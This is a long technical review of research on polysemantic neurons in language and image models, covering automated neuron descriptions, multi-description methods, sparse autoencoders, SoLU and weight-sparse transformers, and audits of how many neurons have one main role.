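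One comparison of automated descriptions with a person's used one pole of each of 100 random neurons. The automated descriptions scored 0.61 on average and the expert's 0.55. The expert, a co-author of the study, could see the score and revise, but tried only about three descriptions per neuron. The simulator had also been trained on machine-written descriptions, which might have favored the automated ones. With a simulator without that training, the scores fell to 0.38 and 0.34. The gap was smaller but still statistically significant, so it is fair to say that the automated descriptions at least match an expert's by this measure.

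The measure still uses mostly strong activations, with 20 top texts and 5 random ones. Under the simplified formula from earlier, a description that made no false predictions but covered only 37% of the firings in these texts would score 0.61. This is only a rough guide, because real activations vary in strength. The 0.61 is not directly comparable with the 0.151 of Bills and colleagues, who used a different model, different texts and a different simulator.

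Using the descriptions exposed some of their gaps. Choi and colleagues found "bible" neurons that were active on text unrelated to the Bible. They also found that neurons important to a model's answer often had activations below the range their descriptions covered, so someone relying on those descriptions would be applying them to activations for which they had not been checked.

Human ratings of descriptions can have the same weakness. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) point out that earlier studies asked people only whether a description matched the inputs that activated the neuron most strongly. They designed a cheaper and more accurate crowd-sourced evaluation that also covers other inputs.

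### Several descriptions for one neuron

A more direct remedy for polysemanticity is to give each neuron several descriptions. In *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025) sampled 1,000 excerpts from the top 1% of a neuron's activations, which covers a wider range than a list of 20. They sorted the excerpts into five clusters by meaning and had Gemini 1.5 Pro describe each cluster.

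A language model then wrote new texts to fit each description, and the researchers measured how well the neuron's activation separated these from ordinary text. The measure, AUC, is the probability that a text written to fit the description activates the neuron more than an ordinary text does, so 0.5 is chance level.

| Descriptions | GPT-2 XL | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Best of the neuron's five | 0.85 | 0.71 |
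| Average of the neuron's five | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| Best of five taken from other neurons | 0.65 | not tested |
| Average of five taken from other neurons | 0.52 | not tested |
| One description from an earlier method | 0.64 | 0.55 |

Kopf and colleagues emphasise the first row, but having five attempts is an advantage in itself. In GPT-2 XL, the best of five descriptions borrowed from other neurons did as well as a single description written for the neuron. The average description was about as good as one produced by Bills and colleagues' method. The best description is clearly better than chance selection can explain, but many of the others seem to describe things that hardly activate the neuron, especially in Llama.

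Kopf and colleagues measure polysemanticity by the average similarity between a neuron's five descriptions. A low value might mean that the neuron has several meanings or that some of the descriptions are wrong. One neuron in GPT-2 XL that the earlier work had labelled "possibly monosemantic" received descriptions about quantities, personal experiences and the word "a" before certain nouns. These are so common in English that they could turn up in almost any group of excerpts. The measure agreed well with a person's judgment, but that person was a co-author who rated only six examples.

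*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) doesn't fix the number of a neuron's meanings in advance. GPT-4o drafts several broad descriptions from the neuron's top examples and splits them into single conditions, such as "fires on the symbol #". An algorithm then clusters these conditions, and GPT-4o rewrites one description from each cluster up to five times, using the simulation score as feedback. The method aims to separate kinds of text, but it clusters fragments of descriptions rather than the texts themselves.

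The procedure was applied to the 200 most frequently active neurons in each of four layers of three models. The neurons averaged 4.5 to 5.5 meanings in Llama-3.1-8B, but only 2.2 to 2.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. Neurons that fire often may respond to a wider range of inputs than most, so these averages may not hold for a typical neuron. Rewriting the descriptions raised the score by about 0.05 to 0.10 in every layer. The main comparison was with the same procedure without rewriting, so it shows that feedback helps but doesn't show that several descriptions are better than one.

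The published examples also show how the count of meanings can be wrong. Choi and colleagues' method described one Llama neuron as responding to American towns such as Corvallis and Rolla, often in connection with a university. *NeuronScope* replaced this with three descriptions: the word "Rolla", towns known for a notable institution, and any town in the world. The first two are special cases of the third, so the three descriptions seem to express one meaning at different levels of detail.

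A meaning can also get lost between the first draft and the final descriptions. For another neuron, the first draft was about calculation, with triggers such as "Calculate" and "Compute", but none of the six final descriptions mentions it. Several of them also overlap, including two about comments in code.

### An index for image networks

Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, tried to measure polysemanticity with a single number. They studied ResNet-50, a network that classifies images. For each neuron, they took the 50 image patches that activated it most, converted them to vectors with CLIP, and sorted them into two to five clusters. The index multiplies three scores:

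PSI = Ŝ × Q̂ × D̂

Ŝ measures how well separated the clusters are, and Q̂ measures how closely they follow the dataset's image categories. D̂ measures how much better each cluster matches its best phrase than its second-best, from a list of 1,602 phrases. Each score runs from 0 to 1, with 0.5 at chance level, so a neuron with no structure should have an index of about 0.125.

The index separated real neurons from randomised data almost perfectly in the last group of layers (AUC 0.987) and nearly as well in the group before it (0.940). Neurons in the last group also had higher index values. Gupta and Kumar conclude that polysemanticity increases with depth, but two of the three scores depend on categories and phrases that mostly name objects, so a neuron in an earlier layer that responded to two unrelated textures might get a low value.

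The definitions of Ŝ and D̂ have more basic problems. To find the chance level for Ŝ, the paper rotates all of a neuron's vectors together. This leaves the distances between them unchanged, so any real clusters should survive in the supposedly random data. D̂ checks whether each cluster has a clear name but not whether the names differ, so two clusters of dog faces could both score well. The rankings are also unstable. Using 40 patches instead of 50 gave a rank correlation of only about 0.4 with the original ranking.

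Gupta and Kumar also tested 10 high-scoring neurons by replacing the patch that activated each one most. Another patch from the same cluster raised the activation, while a patch from the neuron's other cluster lowered it. They take this as evidence that the clusters are real. But if the neuron responds to both kinds of patch, the second replacement should also have kept the activation high. Perhaps a patch has to fit the rest of the image, in which case the neuron's activation depends on more than the patch itself.

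### Matching a new input to a meaning

None of these methods tests whether a user can work out which meaning applies when the neuron fires on a new input. Transluce's descriptions help if the two meanings have opposite signs. PRISM and *NeuronScope* list candidate meanings, and the index for image networks estimates whether a neuron needs such a list.

A user who can see the input may be able to read it and choose the description that fits. If the "days of the week" neuron fires on "Facebook", the word shows that the description doesn't apply. PRISM could automate this choice by finding which of the neuron's five clusters is most similar to a new excerpt, and the image clusters would allow the same. But these methods identify the meaning from the input and don't use the neuron's activation to tell the candidates apart.

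Reading the input is less helpful when it contains several of the candidates, or when the user wants to know what the model has inferred beyond the text. The activations of other neurons can then provide the missing evidence, if the descriptions of those neurons are accurate enough. Descriptions based on a neuron's connections, such as those that agents wrote for Tigges and colleagues, could help the user choose which other neurons to check.

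A direct test would hide the input and ask a judge to guess which of a neuron's listed meanings was present, first from that neuron's activation alone and then with the activations and descriptions of other neurons. The difference in accuracy would show how much the other neurons' descriptions help, which a correlation score for one neuron cannot measure.

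## Learned features and sparse models as replacements for neurons

To work out what made a neuron fire, an observer has to decide which other neurons to check and how much weight to give each. A sparse autoencoder learns these weights from the activations, without anyone naming the features in advance. Researchers can then interpret its learned units, called latents, instead of the neurons. Alternatively, they can train a language model whose own neurons are easier to interpret.

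### How a latent combines the neurons

A sparse autoencoder computes each latent from all the neurons in a layer:

z_j = ReLU(e_j·h + b_j)

Here h lists the neurons' activations, e_j gives latent j's weight for each neuron, and b_j sets its threshold. The autoencoder then tries to reconstruct the activations from the latents:

ĥ = c + Σ z_j·d_j

where d_j is the direction of latent j and c is a constant vector. There are usually many more latents than neurons. In the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, describe, training minimises the average of

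L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ·Σ z_j·‖d_j‖

The first term penalises reconstruction errors. The second penalises the total activity of the latents, so that few are active on any one input. λ sets the balance between the two terms. Without the factor ‖d_j‖, training could lower the penalty by making z_j small and d_j long, without making fewer latents active. Some newer autoencoders replace the penalty with a rule that keeps only the k most active latents.

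Suppose two neurons carry three features, with the directions (1, 0) for "cat", (0.6, 0.8) for "car" and (0, 1) for "dog". The first neuron responds to cats and cars, and the second to cars and dogs. These three latents distinguish the features when one of them is present with strength 1:

z_cat = ReLU(h₁ − 0.75·h₂)

z_car = ReLU(2.5·h₁ + 2.5·h₂ − 2.5)

z_dog = ReLU(h₂ − (4/3)·h₁)

| Input | h₁ | h₂ | z_cat | z_car | z_dog |
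|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| car | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| dog | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| faint cat (strength 0.6) | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| cat and dog | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 2.5 | 0 |

The first neuron's activation is 0.6 for both the car and the faint cat. The second neuron's activation distinguishes them, since it is zero for the cat and 0.8 for the car.

"Car" gets its own latent because of the penalty. The cat and dog latents could reconstruct a car exactly, with activations of 0.6 and 0.8, but the penalty would then be 1.4λ instead of λ.

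It also encourages the mistake in the last row, where the autoencoder mostly activates the car latent. This encoder overshoots, but training would still push a better one toward the wrong answer, because a mixture of 0.25 "cat" and 1.25 "car" reconstructs the activations exactly with a penalty of 1.5λ, while the correct answer has a penalty of 2λ. An active car latent can therefore indicate either a car or a cat with a dog. This matters little if cats and dogs rarely appear together.

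### From 512 neurons to 34 million latents

The Arabic latent described earlier comes from the study that made this method prominent, *Towards Monosemanticity* by Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023). They trained autoencoders on 8 billion samples of activations from a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. The autoencoders had between 512 and 131,072 latents, and they mostly analyzed one with 4,096. Of its latents, 168 were never active on 100 million examples, and another 292 were active on fewer than one in a million.

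The direction of the Arabic latent has coefficients of at least 0.1 in absolute value on 27 neurons, and the three largest are negative. So part of the evidence for Arabic is that certain neurons are less active than usual, which a list of the texts that activate them most would not show.

One author rated latents and neurons without knowing which was which. He saw examples from 11 evenly spaced bands of activation, not just the strongest ones, and rated 412 bands from 162 latents and neurons. The score reflected how specific and consistent an explanation he could find, and the researchers considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. The median was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, which means he could not even form a hypothesis about the typical neuron.

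The difference is large, but it comes from one rater and one very small model. In a larger automated test, Claude used descriptions of each unit to judge which next tokens the unit made more likely. Claude was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing. Latents may not be better for every purpose, since Arora and colleagues later found circuits of neurons about as small as circuits of latents.

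In 2024, Templeton and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. They decomposed the residual stream halfway through the model instead of the MLP neurons, using autoencoders with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token. About 65% of the latents in the largest autoencoder were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, compared with 2% in the smallest.

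### Testing latents against what they replace

Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, compared how well individual units separate labelled concepts. Their main tests used Gemma-2-2B and published autoencoders for it. They compared the autoencoders' latents with components of a layer's hidden-state vector, which are probably easier to outperform than MLP neurons.

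For each unit, the researchers measured how much its activations differed between concepts. The score is

S = √(JSD / log₂ k)

where k is the number of concepts. JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is the entropy of all the activations pooled together minus the average entropy within each concept. A unit scores 0 if every concept produces the same distribution of activations, and 1 if the distributions do not overlap. The table gives the averages over all units.

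| Labels | Concepts | Hidden-state components | 16k latents | 65k latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 4 | 0.343 | 0.539 | 0.600 |
| News topics | 4 | 0.366 | 0.650 | 0.709 |
| Emotions | 6 | 0.322 | 0.431 | 0.446 |
| Encyclopedia topics | 14 | 0.405 | 0.621 | 0.680 |
| Named entities | 7 | 0.308 | 0.581 | 0.621 |

If the concepts are equally common, S² is the share of the uncertainty about the concept that the unit's activation removes. On encyclopedia topics, a component with the average score would remove 16% of the uncertainty, and a latent with the average score in the larger autoencoder would remove 46%. So the latents are much more informative, but one activation would still leave more than half of the uncertainty. The real gap may be smaller, because a unit scores 1 if all its activations come from one concept, and a rarely active latent could meet this condition by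 chance.

Some latents serve several concepts. Of the 80 units with the highest average activation for each part of speech, about 38% were common to all four parts of speech in the base model, and about 18% in the smaller autoencoder.

They also tried to make the model fail on one concept while sparing the others. Their new method uses Bayes' rule to estimate the probability that the target concept caused each activation, then reduces the activation in proportion to that probability. They measured selectivity as the drop in accuracy on the target concept minus the average drop on the others. For encyclopedia topics, selectivity rose from 0.113 with components to 0.399 with latents from one of the larger autoencoders. The method was more selective with latents than with components in 38 of 40 comparisons.

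Zeroing the selected units was more selective with latents in only 19 of 40 comparisons. For parts of speech, zeroing latents was not selective. If each selected latent had belonged to one concept, zeroing should have worked well. Choosing latents by average activation may have included some that are active on almost any text.

In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (2024, revised 2026), Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues tested how well people recognise what units in image networks respond to. They recruited 481 participants and used 80 neurons from each of two networks, ResNet50 and VGG16. For each neuron, they took the 300 images that activated it most and used non-negative matrix factorisation to learn ten directions from its layer's activations on those images. They then chose the direction that was most often the strongest. Non-negative matrix factorisation resembles a sparse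 autoencoder but allows no negative values in its directions or their strengths.

In each trial, a participant saw nine images that strongly activated a neuron or direction and nine that did not, then chose which of two new images belonged with the first group. In the second and third experiments, the researchers matched the object categories of the two groups as closely as they could, because participants could otherwise sometimes answer correctly just by noticing that, say, only one group contained monkeys.

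| Experiment | Correct for neurons | Correct for learned directions |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet50, matched categories | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16, matched categories | 77.1% | 81.5% |

Guessing would be right 50% of the time. If participants guessed whenever they didn't recognise the pattern, the second row means that they recognised it in about 52% of neuron trials and 70% of direction trials. Participants found the learned directions easier in deeper layers, but there was no statistically reliable trend like this for neurons. The networks looked equally interpretable when participants judged neurons, but ResNet50 looked more interpretable when they judged directions.

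The design gives the directions some advantage, because the researchers chose one of ten directions to fit the images that most strongly activate each neuron but did not choose among neurons in the same way. It also tests only strong activations and doesn't show how easily people could interpret a dictionary learned for a whole layer.

### Why latents can be ambiguous

Weak activations of a latent are often less specific than strong ones, as with the Arabic latent. Templeton and colleagues found a latent in Claude 3 Sonnet whose strongest activations were nearly all on references to the Golden Gate Bridge. It also activated more weakly on other San Francisco landmarks and similar bridges elsewhere. This could mean that the model represents related ideas in similar directions, or that the autoencoder has not separated them well.

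A latent can also combine features because the autoencoder has too few latents. According to Shi and colleagues, narrow autoencoders tend to merge features that often occur together, and allowing the wrong number of latents to be active at once can have the same effect. But if the model itself represents those features as one, the merged latent may describe the model correctly.

A latent's inactivity can also be ambiguous. The word "short" begins with S, so an accurate autoencoder might activate both a latent for words beginning with S and a latent for "short". If their directions have length 1 and are at right angles, the sparsity penalty is 2λ. The autoencoder can reconstruct the same activations with a penalty of about 1.41λ through absorption, which means leaving the S latent inactive and adding its direction to that of the "short" latent.

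A latent in Gemma-2-2B shows this behaviour. It detects words beginning with S with an F1 score of 0.81, but it is inactive on "short", where a latent for that word is active instead. Ablating the "short" latent reduced the correct letter's lead over the average wrong letter by more than 6 logits, while ablating any other latent changed it by at most 0.5. Someone who reads only the S latent would therefore conclude that the model does not represent the S in "short". Average absorption rates reached about 0.35 across the autoencoders tested on this spelling task, though the rate depends on hand-set thresholds. Similarly, the Arabic latent often misses the prefix "al-", where another Arabic latent is active.

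A larger autoencoder can also split a latent into several. Bricken and colleagues found one latent for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, in an autoencoder with 512 latents, and three in an autoencoder with 4,096. One of the three responded mostly to letters, another mostly to digits, and the third to base64 that encoded readable text. The researchers had not expected the model to make this last distinction, so splitting can reveal something new.

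But the objective can favour splitting features even when the data contains no finer ones. Shi and colleagues describe artificial data generated from only two features, on which an autoencoder with 1,000 randomly constructed latents achieved a lower loss than the best one with two latents, for a wide range of penalties.

### Different runs and different sizes

If latents corresponded to the features a network uses, training the autoencoder again should recover mostly the same ones. Paulo and Belrose found that it often doesn't in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025). For an MLP in Llama 3 8B, autoencoders with about 131,000 latents each shared only 30% of them when trained from different random starting weights.

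Other autoencoders are more reproducible. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders with 16,384 latents each on the residual stream of GPT-2. They counted a latent as reappearing in another run if its direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with that of any latent in that run. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Most latents reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none.

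The unstable latents fired less often (on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones) and tended to respond to spelling, capital letters or punctuation. Removing them damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions less than removing a quarter as many stable latents did.

But the unstable latents in different runs covered much the same part of activation space. This is similar to the 45° code, where two sets of axes describe the same plane equally well. If different runs learn different axes, a description of one unstable latent may not apply to any latent in another run. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from several runs and kept the most reproducible ones to build autoencoders that were more stable and reconstructed the activations about as well.

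Latents also change with the size of the autoencoder. In one experiment reviewed by Shi and colleagues, researchers trained a second sparse autoencoder, with 2,304 latents, on the directions of 49,152 GPT-2 latents. It explained 55% of the variance in those directions using about four of its own latents for each. Many of the original latents therefore look like combinations of simpler parts, but the experiment didn't test whether the model itself uses those parts.

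### Errors in reconstruction and misleading scores

Interpreting every latent would still leave out whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. When Bricken and colleagues replaced the MLP activations with the reconstruction from 4,096 latents, the model kept 79% of the improvement in prediction that the MLP provides. With their largest autoencoder, it kept 94.5%. In Claude 3 Sonnet, the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained.

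The reconstruction error, the part of the activation that the latents fail to capture, can affect the model's behaviour. Researchers who trace circuits through latents often add these errors back as separate terms so that the model keeps working. Shi and colleagues report that removing these terms from the residual stream severely disrupted one set of circuits. Someone who checks only the latents might therefore miss what explains a particular output.

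Good scores don't guarantee that latents reflect anything the network learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models and on copies with random weights. A language model described each latent, then used the description to judge whether marked tokens in a text activated that latent. The scores were often similar for trained and random models, especially at larger sizes, and so were the reconstruction measures.

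A network with random weights still gives each token a consistent vector, so an autoencoder can learn a latent that responds to one token and is easy to describe. When Heap and colleagues gave every occurrence of a token a new random vector, the interpretability scores fell to about chance. In later layers, the trained models' latents responded to a wider variety of tokens, while the random models' latents still responded mainly to a few.

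Bricken and colleagues had seen a clearer difference in their one-layer model. After they shuffled its weights, many latents responded to single tokens, and the researchers could make little sense of most of the others. They also showed that latents in the trained model had the expected effects on its output, which is stronger evidence than a good description.

### Training models with more readable neurons

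An autoencoder leaves the original network unchanged. In an early attempt to make the neurons themselves easier to read, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the usual nonlinearity with

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

where x lists the inputs to all the neurons in a layer. Softmax turns these inputs into positive weights that add up to 1, with most of the weight on the largest. The neurons therefore compete:

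SoLU(4, 1, 4, 1) ≈ (2, 0, 2, 0)

SoLU(4, 0, 0, 0) ≈ (4, 0, 0, 0)

SoLU(1, 1, 1, 1) = (1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4)

A feature concentrated on one neuron keeps its strength, while one spread evenly over four neurons becomes much weaker. This should make the network more likely to represent features with their own neurons.

With only this change, models performed as well as ordinary models that were 30–50% smaller. Adding a normalisation step after the nonlinearity restored their performance, but this step also rescales small activations, which may let features spread over many neurons again.

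Raters spent a minute or two looking at the examples that activated each neuron most strongly and judged whether one rule explained at least 80% of them. In models with up to 40 layers, about 60% of neurons passed, compared with 35% in ordinary models. In the largest model, with 64 layers, the figures were 42% and 33%. Elhage and colleagues later lost confidence in this test because it left out weaker activations.

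Bricken and colleagues gave up on trying to get monosemantic neurons by making activations sparse. They had trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, and the neurons were still not clearly interpretable. They explain why using an example with a single neuron that can only fire or stay silent. Each input contains one of four equally common features, and each feature is followed by a different token. If the neuron fires on one feature, the lowest possible loss is (3/4)·ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If it fires on two, the lowest possible loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Training would therefore favour the polysemantic neuron, even though nothing is in superposition.

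Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, made the connections sparse instead. They trained small transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron could read from and write to only a few places in the residual stream, which made the model less likely to spread a concept over many neurons. The team also set all but about a quarter of the activations to zero.

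The researchers tested 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to end quoted text with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could do it with the rest of the model fixed at its average values. The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with the same overall prediction error.

The quotation-mark circuit has nine connections and uses two MLP neurons. One neuron's signal is positive for either kind of opening quotation mark, while the other's is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark. The circuit therefore needs both neurons' signals to choose the right closing mark.

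These models are not always easy to read. Only some components of the circuits had one meaning across all the training text. On harder tasks, concepts were often still spread over several components that also did other things. Gao and colleagues suggest that a little superposition may be useful to the model, or that much wider models might avoid it.

The main drawback of weight-sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. At a fixed total size, making the weights sparser made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Adding more neurons while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same improved both.

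The models in this comparison had between 0.9 million and 14.8 million nonzero weights. Even GPT-2 XL, from 2019, has about a hundred times as many parameters as the largest. The researchers had not managed to exceed tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable, and they do not expect the method to produce a leading model.

"Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits" suggests using weight-sparse models to study ordinary ones. In a preliminary experiment, the researchers trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary model, along with mappings that translate activations between the two at each layer. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary model, which became much more likely to write a single mark after a double one. A similar test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon,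 had a weaker effect. These results suggest that the sparse model's signals correspond to something in the ordinary model, but they cover only two simple tasks in a four-layer network.

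## How many neurons in current language models have one main role

Sparse autoencoders and specially trained models are less necessary if ordinary neurons are already easy to interpret. In 2023, few seemed to be. Cammarata, who started the OpenAI project that described GPT-2 XL's neurons, says about 1.7% of them were interpretable "by our most generous measure". According to his October 2026 essay, he and his colleagues estimate from preliminary audits that roughly 90% of the neuron poles in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and the researchers do not yet understand about 2–4%.

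### Where the difference comes from

These percentages come from different tests as well as different models. The table sets them beside two others from earlier sections.

| Source | Model | What passes | Share that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bills and colleagues, 2023 | GPT-2 XL | a neuron whose description scores at least 0.8 | just over 0.3% |
| Same project, most generous measure | GPT-2 XL | an "interpretable" neuron | 1.7% |
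| Elhage and colleagues, 2022 | ordinary transformers with up to 40 layers | a neuron for which one rule seems to explain at least 80% of the strongest examples | 35% |
| Cammarata, 2026 | Qwen3-32B | a pole with one main job, perhaps with related offshoots | 90% |

The models in the first three rows date from 2022 or earlier, yet the results range from under 1% to 35%. To score 0.8, a description has to predict a neuron's activations token by token. The 2022 raters only had to find a rule that fit most of the strongest examples, so a neuron with many unexplained weak activations could pass.

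The 0.8 threshold would still be demanding with a newer model and better descriptions. In the sample where automated descriptions of Llama 3.1 8B's neurons were compared with an expert's, the automated ones averaged 0.61. If no score was negative, at most about three quarters of them could have scored 0.8 or more, so 90% of the sample could not have met the 2023 threshold.

Cammarata's criterion is also more lenient because it counts each neuron's positive and negative poles separately. If 10% of all poles fail, between 10% and 20% of neurons have at least one failing pole, depending on how often both poles of the same neuron fail. A neuron that passes at both poles can still have two unrelated roles, one for each sign.

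He lists other choices that affect the number, and a big one is how weak an activation to include. A neuron for the Titanic, for instance, also activates weakly on other voyages, steam engines and other technology of the period. He thinks weak activations mostly add related things and seldom make a readable neuron unreadable.

The number of meanings found also depends on how the cut-off is set. Suppose a neuron's 97th-percentile activation is 1 and its maximum is 20. A cut-off at the 97th percentile would include every activation above 1, while a cut-off at half the maximum would include only those above 10, so an auditor would probably find fewer meanings with the second. The auditor must also decide what counts as one job, such as whether closely related idioms in two languages are one job or two.

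Judging by strong activations, Cammarata found that about 97% of the cases in the sets he studied more closely were not arbitrary mixtures. He notes that the samples were small. If 97 out of 100 randomly chosen poles passed, the true share could plausibly be from about 92% to 99%, even if every judgment were correct. He included an overall number because early reviewers "felt unanchored" without one, and he warns against treating it as precise.

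A model's design can make a large difference to results on the same test. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a model with TopK sparsity, which keeps only the strongest activations. GPT-4o-mini described each of 100 random neurons in this model from the examples that activated it most strongly, then used the description to sort 20 new examples, half of which activated the neuron. It sorted 86.6% of them correctly, 43% better than for an ordinary model with the same prediction error.

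That puts the ordinary model at about 61%, compared with 50% for guessing. The difference in design alone therefore raised the descriptions' score from 11 points above chance to 37. But neurons in an ordinary model can still do badly on such a test in 2026.

Someone could measure how much of the change since 2023 comes from the models by running the 2026 audit on GPT-2 XL and the 2023 scoring on Qwen3-32B. On 28 November 2026, inneratom-ai announced a labelling study of the 90% figure, but the results are not out yet.

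### Sorting a neuron's firings by what they do

In the companion paper to Cammarata's essay, Tigges and colleagues replaced the overall judgment with a more explicit procedure. They looked in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B for three signs that neurons might be the wrong thing to study: that neurons rarely have an identifiable role of their own, that they take extreme values on inputs too varied for any short description, or that the descriptions are too vague to predict when a neuron fires and how strongly.

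They use the term "subcircuit" for the neurons that drive a given neuron together with those that use its output. They cluster each neuron's subcircuits into modes, one for each computational function. For example, a neuron that fires in a recipe and in a chemistry protocol might be promoting a unit of measurement in both, and its subcircuits for the two texts would then belong to the same mode.

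Most neurons had only one mode, or one that was far more important to the model's output than the rest. The other neurons had only a few important modes. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, but claim that a neuron's *important* firings have a small set of functions.

Weighting a neuron's modes by importance can hide a rare mode. Suppose a neuron fires 1,000 times in one mode and 10 times in another, and every firing has the same effect on the output. The main mode accounts for about 99% of the total effect, but on the other 10 inputs, all of the neuron's effect comes from the rare mode. We can learn little about such inputs from an average over ordinary text.

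A role can also look more definite than it is when researchers infer it from a circuit. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) responds to Cammarata's essay, which illustrates its case with selected groups of neurons. The study uses two-step questions, like the one about the capital of the state containing Dallas, on models from three families. Its researchers took the group of neurons that a demonstration would report and tested every subset of it. (A group of ten has 1,023 subsets, not counting the empty one, so nobody could do this for a circuit of hundreds.)

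In one study, more than one group of neurons could be enough to produce the same behaviour. Alternative groups were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. Someone who reports one sufficient group may therefore be describing only one of several ways the model can produce the answer, especially on difficult questions. The existence of alternatives does not make the neurons in that group polysemantic, but it weakens the case that a readable group is the only mechanism.

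### Colorado and tornadoes

Tigges and colleagues describe a neuron with a main mode for Colorado and a rare one for tornadoes. Spelling may link them, as in the "iy" and "diy" example of recursive generalisation, because "Colorado" and "tornado" both end in "ado". The neuron's output vector is the same in both modes, so separating the two meanings has to depend on what the other active parts of the model contribute. Their paper includes two circuit case studies of how a model separates dissimilar meanings.

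An example with invented numbers shows how much reading two other neurons might help. Suppose 98% of the neuron's strong firings are on Colorado and 2% are on tornadoes. A weather neuron is active on 80% of the tornado firings and 2% of the Colorado ones. A neuron for US states is active on 20% of the tornado firings and 90% of the Colorado ones. If the two neurons are independent once we know the cause, Bayes' rule gives the following:

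| Weather neuron | US states neuron | Probability that the cause is a tornado |
|---|---|---|
| not read | not read | 0.02 |
| active | not read | 0.45 |
| active | inactive | 0.87 |
| active | active | 0.15 |
| inactive | active | 0.001 |

The weather neuron's activation alone is not enough to identify a tornado, because Colorado also activates it and is by far the more common cause. A tornado is likely when the weather neuron is active but the US states neuron is not. This calculation assumes that each activation has only one cause, so it would fail for a report of a tornado in Colorado.

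Tracing the circuit gives better evidence than checking which neurons are active at the same time. An earlier neuron i with activation a_i adds a_i·w_out,i to the residual stream, so its direct contribution to the Colorado neuron's gate input is

a_i·(w_out,i·w_gate)

leaving aside normalisation. If the weather neuron's activation is 5 and the dot product is 0.4, it raises the gate input by 2. If the dot product is zero, the weather neuron is active but contributes nothing directly to the gate. The same calculation with w_up gives its contribution to the up term. Attention and intermediate neurons can also carry its influence indirectly, so a complete trace has to follow those paths as well.

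No one can use this evidence without knowing that the tornado mode exists. If it accounts for 1% of a neuron's strong firings, a random sample of 100 of them has a 37% chance of missing it. With 300 firings, the chance falls to 5%. Even if a sample includes one or two tornado firings, that may be too few for a clustering method to form a separate mode.

### What the model loses without weak activations

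Tigges and colleagues found that zeroing the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations raised the model's loss by only 2.9%, which is their main argument for focusing on strong activations. They also report that most of a neuron's influence comes from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd.

A 2.9% rise in loss is small on average. If the loss were originally 2 nats per token, perplexity would increase by about 6%. But the same average could result if 99% of tokens were unaffected and the loss on each of the others rose by 5.8 nats, which would make the correct token about 330 times less likely.

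Reasoning may be one ability where the average is misleading. Part of the paper is about restoring reasoning with "double-negative" activations, in which the gate input and the up term are both negative. These activations are positive but tend to be small, so a rule that keeps only the strongest activations will usually drop them. Gerstner and Schütze could make sense of their neuron for "again" only after they looked at double-negative activations.

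The 97th percentile is also a loose threshold, because 3% of tokens lie above it. If a neuron's main subject comes up on one in 1,000 tokens, that subject can account for at most a thirtieth of the activations above the threshold. The rest would have other causes, even if the strongest activations were all on the main subject. "One main job" would then describe the neuron's strongest activations or its total effect, not its typical activation above the threshold.

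### Smaller shares, larger numbers

The 23 open models that inneratom-ai tested for the same 2.9% rise in loss have between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. Seventeen are dense (every neuron runs on every token) and six are mixture-of-experts models.

In all four dense families, larger models needed more neurons, but these made up a smaller share of their total. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% while the total number of neurons grew 36-fold.

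| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Rise in neurons needed | Rise in parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× | 100× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× | 23× |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× | 7× |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× | 4× |

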